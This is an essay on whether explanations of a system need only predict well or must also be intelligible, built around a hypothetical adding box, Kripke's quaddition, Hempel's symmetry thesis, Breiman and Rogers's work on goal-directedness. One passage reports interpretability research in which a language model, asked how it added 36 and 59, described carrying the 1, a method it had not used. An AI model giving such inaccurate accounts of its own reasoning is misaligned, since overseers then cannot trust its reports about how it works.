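# Intelligibility and predictive accuracy as standards for explaining a system's behaviour

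## What is being asked of an explanation

In the philosophy of science, an explanation is roughly an answer to a "why" question. The thing to be explained, called the *explanandum*, may be a single event, such as an eclipse, or a recurring pattern of behaviour, such as the tides. Philosophers disagree about what an answer must have to count as an explanation. A sailor can predict the tides from a table without knowing why the water rises, but some philosophers hold that a description that predicts perfectly leaves nothing further to explain. Others require that somebody be able to follow the description, or that it name the real causes, or that it connect the workings of a system with what those workings mean.

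The dispute applies to explanations of planets, people and machines. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats neural networks as an extreme case, because researchers have every number inside the network and can compute its output for any input, but still do not understand the system. A much simpler machine is enough to show how the positions differ.

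### The adding box

A sealed box has a display and two dials that each turn from 0 to 99. With the dials at 36 and 59, the display shows 95. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 settings, and someone has tried them all. Three people give accounts of the box. The first provides a table listing the displayed number for every setting. The second says only "it adds". The third provides a wiring diagram of every component and connection, from which an engineer with enough time could work out the display for any setting.

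*Predictive accuracy* is how closely an account's predicted outputs match the observed ones. All three accounts predict 10,000 out of 10,000 outputs correctly, but they differ in what they leave out.

The table doesn't show how its lines are connected, for example how the 95 for 36 and 59 relates to the 96 for 36 and 60. A reader who spots the pattern has arrived at "it adds". The table is also practical only because the box has few possible inputs. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the number of cases for two five-digit numbers as ten billion. Nobody would list them all, and a sample could easily miss awkward sums like 55555 + 44445, in which a carried 1 runs through every digit, because they make up only 0.002 per cent of the total.

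"It adds" leaves out what happens inside the box. The wiring diagram shows the switches and voltages, but nothing in it indicates that one pattern of voltages stands for thirty-six, or that the circuit has anything to do with numbers.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) used a similar machine, a supermarket cash register, to argue that a complete understanding requires explanations at several levels. The top level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level covers how it represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to combine them. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr thought these levels were only loosely connected, since many algorithms can compute the same sums and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. In his terms, "it adds" is half of the top level (the what without the why), the diagram is the bottom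 level, and none of the three accounts includes the algorithm.

### A fault, and an input of 100

Suppose someone drops the box, and afterwards it shows 85 for 36 and 59. The owner of the table can see that one line no longer holds, but has to try the other 9,999 to find out whether they still do. The table also gives no basis for calling 85 wrong, because if the box had always shown 85, the table would contain 85 and its predictions would be perfect. The explanation "it adds" does provide one, but it doesn't show what broke.

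An engineer with the diagram can do more. Suppose the box works on decimal digits, and the fall has cut the connection that carries a 1 from the units to the tens. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more and so need a carry. The engineer can therefore work out, before testing any settings, that 4,500 of the 10,000 settings now give a total exactly ten too low and the other 5,500 are unaffected. But a diagram that shows the cut describes the damaged circuit just as accurately as the old diagram described the sound one. The engineer has to refer to what the box is for in order to call the cut a fault.

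Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. They also tend to fail differently when damaged. If the box had stored 10,000 ready-made answers in a memory, the fall might have spoiled a single cell and a single answer. The pattern of errors is therefore evidence about the inside of the box that the correct sums alone could not give.

Suppose someone fits a new dial that goes up to 100, and sets the dials to 100 and 5. The table has no entry for this setting. The description "it adds" suggests 105. The diagram's answer depends on the wiring. If the box takes in each number as two decimal digits, there is no wire for the leading 1, so 100 arrives as 00 and the display shows 5. If it takes in each number as seven binary digits, it can accept any number up to 127, and the display can show 105. These two boxes would agree on all 10,000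 recorded settings but give different results for this new one.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a puzzle of this shape famous in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out, a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, *quaddition*:

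x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5.

The person's past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition, and if the person meant quaddition, as the sceptic suggests, the right reply to "68 plus 57" is 5. Kripke asked whether any fact about the person settles which function they meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody means, but it is the correct reply only if "plus" means addition.

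If 100 replaces 57 in the definition of quaddition, "it quadds" predicts the box's output at all 10,000 settings as well as "it adds" does. A display of 5 for 100 and 5 would then be an error if the box adds, but correct if it quadds. The fact that the box is a physical machine does not obviously help settle which function it computes. Kripke rejected the reply that a machine can embody addition, because machines break down, and anyone who calls an output a breakdown has already assumed which function the machine ought to compute.

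No one would suspect a shop's adding machine of computing an invented function like quaddition, but trained systems give more cause for suspicion. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compared several models' accuracy at addition on numbers within and beyond the lengths they were trained on. Accuracy was nearly perfect within the trained lengths and collapsed beyond them, although the rule for addition is the same for numbers of any length. Someone who had seen only the shorter sums and concluded that the models add would have predicted their answers to those sums very well, but would have been wrong about what the models were doing.

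### Following an account, and matching the machine

"Why does the box show 95?" can mean why it shows 95 for this setting and not 85, or why it shows sums at all. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, make the same point with the question of why a certain car is red. Perhaps the car reflects light of a certain wavelength, or someone painted it, or red is the owner's favourite colour, or the dealer had no other colour. All of these may be true at once, and which of them explains anything depends on who is asking and for what purpose. So before comparing accounts of the box, one has to specify what is to be explained.

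Even with the explanandum fixed, an account can be correct but useless to the person who receives it. An account is *intelligible* to a person or community if they can follow it and reason with it, not merely run it. Anyone who can read numerals can run the table. A shopkeeper can reason with "it adds" and will expect, for instance, that swapping the two dials makes no difference. The wiring diagram is intelligible to an electrical engineer but probably not to the shopkeeper.

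*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) draws a related contrast between interpretability, which depends on the user's knowledge and vocabulary, and completeness, which increases as an explanation lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every operation in a program is perfectly complete, but no one could follow such a list for ResNet, a widely used image-classification network, because it would contain about ten billion operations for a single picture.

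Whether an explanation is faithful to the system is a separate question, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two easily confused senses of "faithful". *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the explanation and the system agree on inputs and outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps the system takes. Under their definition for neural networks, the intermediate value *s*ᵢ that the explanation gives for each layer *i* should closely match the value *x*ᵢ that the network produces there, over a stated range of input data.

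The method children learn at school adds 36 and 59 in steps: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 and 5 and 1 make 9. As an account of the box, this is behaviourally faithful on every recorded setting. To find out whether it is also explanatorily faithful, someone has to open the box and look for a part that holds the carried 1 whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, and then look for the other steps. A box that stores 10,000 ready-made answers has no such part. The school method would predict every display of that box without describing anything that happens inside it. The plain table would be explanatorily faithful if offered as a description of the box's memory. "It adds" mentions no steps, so it can be faithful only behaviourally.

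Language models provide real cases of different procedures that a person could not tell apart by watching only the sums they produce. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers had considered that it might use a memorised table or the school method. They found parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the total and another its exact last digit, which then combine to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, a method that also gives 95 but that it had not used. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as points along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating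 this helix.

Both kinds of faithfulness are matters of degree. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that faithfulness may be approximate and always holds relative to a range of inputs. For example, an account of the box can be faithful for inputs from 0 to 99 and fail at 100. They also stress that the quality of an explanation depends in part on the goals and abilities of whoever is interpreting.

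### The machine and the shop

Explaining a system is different from explaining the part of the world that the system models. If the box sits on a shop counter and its dials stand for prices, we can ask why the shop needs a machine that adds rather than one that multiplies. Marr's answer for the cash register starts from what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition, and none of them is a fact about the inside of the machine. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) conclude from Marr's account that explaining why a system needs to compute a certain function requires looking outside the mechanism, to its environment and the tasks there.

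The two explananda can differ. Suppose the shop announces that the cheaper of any two items is half price. Goods marked 36 and 59 now cost 18 + 59 = 77 if the customer buys them together and 95 if the customer pays for them separately. Splitting the pile now changes the total, so addition is no longer the right operation, but the box still shows 95. An engineer can explain completely and correctly why the box shows 95 without explaining anything about what the customer owes.

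Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the two projects in the same way. In much earlier work, researchers wanted to explain a network's results for the sake of some task, such as medical diagnosis, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain the networks themselves. The projects can help each other. Anthropic notes that taking apart a model trained on scientific data can reveal something new about the science. This works only to the extent that relations inside the model resemble relations among the things it represents, and explaining the model alone does not establish that resemblance. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) places the same resemblance at the centre of Marr's "why".

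### Four answers

One view is that an explanation needs only predictive accuracy. On this view, the table, "it adds" and the wiring diagram explain the box's recorded behaviour equally well, and one could be better than another only if it gave better predictions for further settings, such as 100. Some versions also penalise each account for its description length, the bits needed to state it and to correct its errors, which favours "it adds" over 10,000 lines. A perfect oracle, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison for a source of predictions without reasons, would have everything an explanation needs.

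Others hold that an explanation has to be intelligible to the people who receive it. Besold and Uckelman, for example, argue that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. It must also be at least approximately true. On this view, "It adds" explains the box to the shopkeeper. The wiring diagram does not explain it to him, even though it is accurate in every detail, but it may explain the box to the engineer.

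Besold and Uckelman, who oppose the realist view, describe it as holding that one event explains another only if a genuine relation exists between them, whether or not anybody knows of it. On this view, the explanation of the box's behaviour is whatever inside it actually makes the display show 95. The wiring diagram comes closest to giving this. The school method, however many people find it clear, fails as an explanation if the box never carries a 1.

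The remaining answer asks for both a formal description of the system's parts, states and rules and an interpretation that assigns them meanings. For the box, this would be the wiring diagram plus a key saying that one pattern of voltages stands for 36, another for 59, and a certain wire for the carried 1. The diagram and key must fit together, so that running the circuit and then using the key to read the result gives the same number as using the key to read the inputs and then adding them. Gauderis and colleagues develop a mathematical version of this idea for neural networks, in which an explanation based on the network's structure has to agree with one based on its behaviour. On this view, "it adds" and the wiring diagram are parts of one explanation, joined by the key.

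## The view that predictive accuracy is enough

People who hold this view think that anything valuable in an explanation eventually shows up in its predictions. They rarely dismiss explanation as worthless. Logicians, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all held versions of the view, most of them with one or two conditions.

### Explanation as prediction after the fact

The logical version comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They treated an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, E, is a sentence describing the event. Its premises are statements of particular circumstances, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ:

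C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ; L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) first gives the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The circumstances are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The tube warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Once the mercury warms, it expands more than the glass did and rises. Anyone who accepts these circumstances and laws as premises can deduce both movements.

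Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true, not just well supported by the evidence available at the time.

None of these conditions depends on whether the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in practice. A person explains the mercury's movement by finding the premises after seeing it move, and predicts the movement by deducing it from the same premises beforehand. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone who considered its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) restated this symmetry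 for deductive explanations and also described an inductive kind.

The standard is strict. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore counted this as an incomplete explanation, which leaves out the laws and most of the circumstances. They also used a minimal notion of cause, in which circumstances "cause" an event when regularities in nature ensure that an event of that kind follows whenever circumstances of that kind occur.

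### Assumptions that are false but forecast well

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover, not by how realistic its assumptions are. For instance, economists assume that firms maximise their profits as if they knew exactly how costs and demand would respond to every decision, although no firm knows this.

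Friedman compared such firms to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles by eye and calculates very quickly. Nobody believes that he does this, but Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same results would not be an expert. Later readers have disagreed about whether Friedman thought the truth of assumptions never matters, or only that every useful theory simplifies.

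The billiard hypothesis has behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness, because it matches the player's shots but does not describe how the player makes them. That omission is harmless when forecasting who will win a match, but it matters when predicting how the player will do in dim light or after three drinks, because those conditions affect the player's eyes and hands, which the formulas leave out.

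Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, put prediction first for a different reason: he distrusted the usual way of modelling data. After thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles, he returned to university and found his fellow statisticians assuming that the data came from a process of a certain form, often a straight-line relation plus random noise. They then estimated the coefficients and read them as facts about nature. He put 98 per cent of statisticians in this "data modeling" culture and the other 2 per cent in a culture that treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that accurately predicted outputs from inputs on fresh data.

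Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions describe the model's mechanism, not nature's. He recalled a study that fitted a linear model of professors' salaries using gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people took that as strong evidence of discrimination, although the analysis had focused on the model at the expense of the problem. Breiman proposed checking a model by seeing how close its output for a given case is to nature's output for the same case. A model that fails this check should not be used to draw conclusions about causes.

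The more accurate predictors were harder to understand. A single decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow. Breiman once showed one to a group of Colorado judges, and it singled out a district with long court delays. One judge remarked that he had known those people were dragging their feet. A "random forest" takes a vote among many such trees and predicts much better. On one test of recognising letters it cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent, and on handwritten digits from 17.1 to 6.2 per cent. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He still valued understanding, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the predictor works.

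Accuracy may require giving up less simplicity than Breiman thought. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that accurate models need not be complex, and that Breiman's idea of a simple model included little beyond linear models and unoptimised decision trees. Part of her argument uses Breiman's own observation that very different models often have almost the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. When so many models are accurate, some of them may well be simple.

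### Facts and insight

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized the view that predictive accuracy is enough at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. He said that statistical work on language "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science. Elsewhere he had compared gathering observations to collecting butterflies and distinguished it from the search for explanatory principles.

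The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that accurate description and insight have always developed together in science. Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that physicists had to estimate from experiments, so it too is a model fitted to data. The ideal gas law leaves out the movements of individual molecules, yet it predicts pressure well and gives an insight that nobody would get by tracking each molecule.

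Norvig also showed that a simple principle can be inaccurate by checking the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone was right 79.3 per cent of the time. Adding the exception reduced accuracy to 75.3 per cent, because words like "science" and "ancient" outnumber those that obey it. As an explanation of English spelling, the full rule is easy to follow but mostly wrong about the cases the exception was added to cover. Yet Norvig conceded that a large table of letter sequences, though it might be ten times more accurate, would offer no concise insight into spelling either. He thought a model would have to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from to offer such insight.

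Norvig's most direct argument uses a custom of the United States Supreme Court, whose justices all shake hands with one another when they convene. If *n* justices attend, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. One can also get this number by adding up each justice's handshakes with more junior colleagues, or by looking it up in a table with ten entries, for *n* from 0 to 9. Norvig holds that these three methods are the same theory, because they give the same number in every possible case, and that any reason for preferring one lies outside the theory.

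The example closely resembles the adding box and raises the same difficulty. Norvig grants that if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would be more useful than the table, because it gives 45 while the table gives no answer. A predictivist can accept this, since it is a difference in predictions. Norvig also grants that the formula would help someone develop a theory of the handshakes between two hockey teams, or prove that the number of people at a meeting who shook an odd number of hands must be even. This advantage lies in what a person can work out with the formula, which is harder to count as a better forecast about the court.

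### Beliefs that rule nothing out

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for prediction by starting with explanations that predict nothing. He imagines an English professor who teaches that a certain novelist is "retropositional", and that the "alienated resublimation" in his books shows this. The professor can define alienated resublimation only as something found in the work of retropositional authors. A student can learn both terms and pass the quiz without expecting anything in particular from the next page of the novels.

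Yudkowsky puts phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought burning things gave off, in the same class. He says believers connected it to fire only after seeing the fire. This is unfair to the eighteenth-century chemists, who did use phlogiston to anticipate the results of some experiments, but he draws a good test from it, which is to ask what a belief leads you to expect and, better still, what it forbids. A belief compatible with all possible experiences explains none of them. The same idea underlies the definition in *Technical Explanation*, a 2020 wiki entry from LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays appear. A technical explanation has to control what people anticipate, whereas a merely verbal one gives them an impression of understanding but no definite expectations.

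Yudkowsky holds that a belief should make some difference to what a person expects, but he rejects the view that beliefs are nothing except forecasts. To predict when you will hear the crash of a bowling ball dropped from a tall building, you need beliefs about gravity and the building's height. With a fall of 120 metres and an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second, the answer is about five seconds, but neither the height nor the acceleration is itself an experience. Atoms, too, are real although no one sees them. His requirement is a necessary condition on good explanations, and it does not by itself make accurate prediction sufficient.

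### Counting the bits

The table for the adding box passes Yudkowsky's test perfectly, since each of its lines forbids every display but one. To say why "it adds" is better, a predictivist can appeal to length. The principle of *minimum description length*, which the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, scores a hypothesis H on data D by adding two quantities:

L(H) + L(D | H).

These are the bits for stating the hypothesis and the bits for correcting its errors, and the lowest total wins.

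The box's sums run from 0 to 198, so each fits in eight bits, which can distinguish 256 values. A table listing all 10,000 sums in a fixed order therefore takes 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 bits. In a simple programming language, the rule `show x+y` has eight characters, which take 64 bits at eight bits each. Neither account needs extra bits to correct errors, so the rule is shorter by a factor of 1,250.

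Correcting an error means picking out one of the 10,000 settings, which takes 14 bits, and giving the right display, which takes eight. At 22 bits per exception, the two kinds of damage from the previous section have very different costs:

| Condition of the box | Account | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Table of 10,000 sums | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
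| Sound | `show x+y` | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| One stored answer spoiled | `show x+y` | 64 | 22 | 86 |
| Carry wire cut | `show x+y` | 64 | 99,000 | 99,064 |
| Carry wire cut | `show x+y-10*(x%10+y%10>9)` | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the last rule, `x%10` stands for the final digit of *x*, and the rule subtracts ten from the sum whenever the final digits add up to more than nine. Someone who wants the shortest account of the damaged box has a strong incentive to find this pattern, since listing the 4,500 wrong displays one by one takes more space than writing out a new table. Looking for a short way to predict the displays can therefore lead a person to the missing carry without opening the box, which is probably the best argument for the predictive view. But a short description can also leave out how a box works. In the row above the two for the cut wire, a box with 10,000 answers in its memory, one of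 them spoiled, gets the description "adds, with one exception", which gives no hint of a memory.

The same scheme works for probabilities. If an account gives the observed display a probability *p*, correcting it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero when *p* is 1, one when it is 1/2, and three when it is 1/8. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, hedging lengthens the correction. Someone who believes only that the box "shows some number", and spreads the probability evenly over all 199 possible displays, needs about 7.6 bits of correction at every setting, nearly as many as writing out the table would take.

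Could all the other merits of an explanation come out of probabilities too? Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that many of them do. They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation E in the light of facts x₁ to xₙ, take logarithms, and split the result into parts:

log p(E | x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ] + log p(E) + a constant.

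The first part, which they call descriptiveness, measures how well E predicts each fact on its own. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better E predicts the facts together than separately. Suppose two explanations of an illness each give a fever a probability of 1/2 and a cough a probability of 1/2. The first says the symptoms always occur together, so it gives the pair a probability of 1/2. The second treats them as independent, so it gives the pair a probability of 1/4. Observing both symptoms in a patient then favours the first explanation by a factor of two, or one bit, even though the two explanations predict each symptom equally well on its own.

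The remaining part, p(E), is the probability given to an explanation before the facts come in, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo put simplicity here. They suggest that conspiracy theorists go wrong by valuing co-explanation too much and simplicity too little, so that they connect everything through an enormous web of hidden plots. They also treat people's preference for explanations that reveal causal mechanisms as part of p(E). The calculation therefore allows for this preference, but the preference does not come from the success of the predictions.

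### Accuracy, power and simplicity

The mathematician Morgan Rogers has worked through the predictive standard in unusual detail in a series of posts on what it means for behaviour to be goal-directed. Rogers starts from the idea that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains it better than other kinds of explanation do. Applying this idea requires a way to score explanations, and Rogers uses three criteria: accuracy, power and simplicity. An accurate explanation predicts what happens and does not predict what fails to happen. A powerful one makes more predictions, about more aspects of the behaviour and under more conditions.

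Accuracy already involves choices. Imagine two forecasts of an animal's path, one exactly right but always a step late, the other right half the time and wildly wrong now and then. Which is more accurate depends on how one measures the distance between paths. Rogers's most general formula avoids single forecasts and lets an explanation *e* spread its bets over the set B of possible behaviours:

accuracy of *e* = ∫_B f(e)(x) b(x) dμ(x).

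Here f(e)(x) is the probability density that the explanation assigns to behaviour x, b(x) represents what was observed, and μ sets the size of each region of B. For the box at 36 and 59, the integral reduces to a sum in which only the probability assigned to 95 matters. "It adds" scores 1, "it shows a number in the nineties" scores 1/10, and "it shows some number" scores 1/199. Vague explanations score lower, so the formula rewards some power as well as accuracy.

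To reward wider scope, Rogers averages accuracy over conditions, weighted by how often each is expected to arise. If one dial now goes up to 100, there are 10,100 settings. The old table covers 10,000 of them, so with equal weights it scores about 0.99. "It adds" scores 1 if the box keeps adding at the new settings, showing 105 for 100 and 5, for example. The box's behaviour does not determine the right weights. A shop that constantly sells goods priced at 100 would give the new settings more weight, which would lower the table's score further.

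How simple a rule is depends on the language used to express it, as Rogers illustrates with multiplication. One rule multiplies a number by 8, and another multiplies it by 3 twice. In a language with "times 8" and "times 3" as basic operations, the first rule takes one step and the second takes two. In a language with only "times 2" and "times 3", the first rule takes three steps and the second still takes two, so the second is now simpler.

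The same thing can happen with Kripke's invented function, quaddition. `show x+y` takes 64 bits and `show x+y if x<100 and y<100 else 5` takes 272, so description length favours adding over quadding on the recorded settings, where their forecasts are identical. But in a language in which "+" means quaddition, `show x+y` describes a quadding box, and addition needs the extra clauses. A standard theorem limits the effect of the choice of language. It states that the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A few hundred bits hardly matter when a rule is compared with an 80,000-bit table, but they can decide between rules of 64 and 272 bits.

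Rogers also accepts that if someone opens a robot and finds the algorithm it runs, a simpler algorithm with the same effects is still the better explanation, because it predicts the robot's behaviour more efficiently. Many people would resist this consequence. It is an application of Occam's razor if the purpose is to account for behaviour, as Rogers's is, but the simpler algorithm is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how the robot works.

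### Flagpoles, barometers and floods

In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon remembers only one major critical article on Hempel and Oppenheim's paper in the ten years after it appeared, though the counterexamples that followed are now standard.

When the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 12 metres high casts a shadow about 16 metres long. One can deduce the shadow's length, *s* = *h*/tan θ, from the pole's height *h*, the sun's angle θ and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, using *h* = *s* tan θ. This second deduction meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, because its premises are true and testable, they include a law, and the conclusion follows from them. Yet the shadow does not explain the pole's height,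 since the pole is 12 metres high because somebody built it that way. In this example, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, the two deductions are equally accurate and differ only in direction.

A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign of a coming storm. Even if it predicted storms perfectly, it would not explain them, because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. Hempel and Oppenheim's account of causes does not rule out the reading as a cause of the storm, because it defines causes by regularities, and the reading and the storm are regularly connected.

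In 1965 Hempel divided the symmetry between explanation and prediction into two claims. He still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he conceded that the converse was open to question. As he pointed out, small white spots inside the cheeks reliably precede the measles rash, but it is doubtful that they explain it.

In a 1959 article on evolutionary theory, Michael Scriven attacked the claim, which Hempel kept, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He argued that biologists can explain past events that nobody could have predicted. Suppose a flood drowns most of the animals in a region and the survivors are those that can swim. Biologists can easily explain afterwards why those animals survived, even though nobody could have predicted it without forecasting the flood. Hempel and Oppenheim have a fair answer.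 They required only that the premises would have allowed a prediction if they had been known in time, and the flood is one of the premises. The theory still predicts that swimmers will do better if a flood comes.

Scriven's paresis case is harder to deal with. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not develop paresis. If the patient does develop it, the syphilis seems to explain why. Hempel replied that this is only a partial explanation, because it leaves out why this patient fell ill when most others with syphilis did not. People who think "because a tyre burst" is already an explanation will side with Scriven, and those who think it is a sketch of one will side with Hempel. Scriven's view fits ordinary usage better,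 but usage alone can't settle what a complete explanation would contain.

### The wasp in the trap

Rogers found a counterexample while trying to make the predictive standard work. A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns. Most people would say that it wanted the sugar. This explanation does rather badly if one scores goals by comparing the wasp's path with the best possible path to each goal, because an ideal sugar-collector would drink, leave and live to collect more. The hypothesis that the wasp wanted to be in the trap fits its path almost perfectly. According to Rogers, it scores better than the sugar explanation under a fairly wide range of ways of measuring accuracy, power and complexity.

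The same problem arises with a weak chess player who loses more games than he wins. If we judge explanations only by how well they fit his behaviour, he may seem to be trying to lose.

Rogers first measured how much reward the behaviour earns under each proposed goal, instead of how closely it matches the ideal behaviour. This helps the sugar explanation, because the wasp did get some sugar. But it still ties having a goal to being good at reaching it, and the explanation that the wasp was seeking the trap still scores perfectly. So Rogers added the agent's limits to the explanation: how far ahead it can reason, what it can perceive, and where its picture of the world is wrong. The improved explanation is that the wasp wanted sugar and did not recognise the trap.

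That explanation is surely closer to the truth, but it takes more bits to state than "it wanted to be trapped" and predicts this one flight no better. The extra length is justified only if the explanation predicts better in other cases, such as when wasps fly to jam jars or fallen fruit. Observers who had only seen wasps fly into baited traps would have no such cases to draw on.

### Forecasts about interference

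An observer could, however, test whether the trap or the sugar attracts the wasps by putting out a trap with no sugar and a dish of sugar with no trap. The best reply to all these counterexamples is that predictions about what happens when someone interferes are predictions too, and a good explanation has to get them right.

This deals with the flagpole and barometer cases. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, but when the shadow shortens because the sun has climbed, the pole stays the same height. Similarly, holding the barometer's needle down with a finger gives no more reason to expect a storm, even though a low reading has always preceded one. The bad explanations, which account for the pole's height by its shadow and the storm by the barometer reading, predict perfectly until somebody intervenes, and then they fail.

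Breiman's Rashomon effect shows how much models with similar predictive accuracy can differ about the effect of an intervention. He gave three equations as examples of models that might have errors within 1 per cent of one another on the same data, each using five of thirty available variables. One includes the term 83.2*x*₁₂, while the other two omit *x*₁₂. If the equations are used to forecast the effect of raising *x*₁₂ by one unit and leaving everything else alone, the first gives a rise of 83.2 and the others give no change. A single experiment could distinguish the first equation from the others, but collecting more observational data might never do so.

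The reply also applies to a system's internal steps. Boxes with identical displays can respond differently to damage. If predictions about such interference count towards accuracy, a predictivist has reason to care which steps the box takes, and the gap between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness narrows.

This gives up much of the original view, because accuracy on the recorded behaviour is no longer enough, however complete the record. The table that got 10,000 out of 10,000 now fails most of the test. A predictivist must also say what counts as interference. Moving the needle with a finger is a fair test only if it changes the reading without also changing the air pressure, and "changing" is a causal word. James Woodward, whose theory of explanation rests on interventions, accepts this openly, since he wants an account of causes. This is harder to accept for a predictivist who hoped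 to replace causes with forecasts. He can list the manipulations in plain physical terms, such as a finger pushing a needle, and ask only for the right forecast after each. But he then needs a reason why these few forecasts about fingers should outweigh thousands of successful ones about the weather, and the natural reason is that they show what depends on what.

An oracle could meet even this wider standard by correctly answering every question of the form "what would happen if someone did this?" and offering nothing else. Someone could learn which parts of the system matter, and in what order, by questioning the oracle patiently. Until someone does so, every correct prediction is available but nobody yet understands the system.

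## The view that an explanation must be intelligible

Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses well without, as far as anyone knows, having a theory of what an eclipse is. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin contrasted them with the early thinkers of Ionia, who had many theories about the heavens but forecast very little. He used the contrast to argue that forecasting something is different from understanding it.

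One Babylonian method of predicting lunar eclipses relied on a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. The Moon enters the Earth's shadow only if it is full and close to one of the two points where its path crosses the Sun's. Full moons come every 29.53 days, and the Moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.21 days. 223 of the longer intervals and 242 of the shorter ones both take about 6,585 days, and the two totals differ by less than an hour. So 223 months after an eclipse, both conditions hold again and another eclipse is likely. An astronomer who had found the cycle in old records could make the prediction by adding 223 months to the date of an earlier eclipse, without knowing why the cycle worked.

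The Ionian philosopher Anaximander taught that the Sun and Moon were wheels of fire wrapped in mist, each visible through a single hole, and that an eclipse happened when something blocked the hole. His theory gives a reason why the Moon goes dark but does not predict when it will. Toulmin did not think such theories were better than the Babylonian tables. He and June Goodfield wrote, in a passage quoted in Science 2.0's *Prediction vs Understanding*, that the Babylonians' work made eclipses predictable but "no more intelligible than before".

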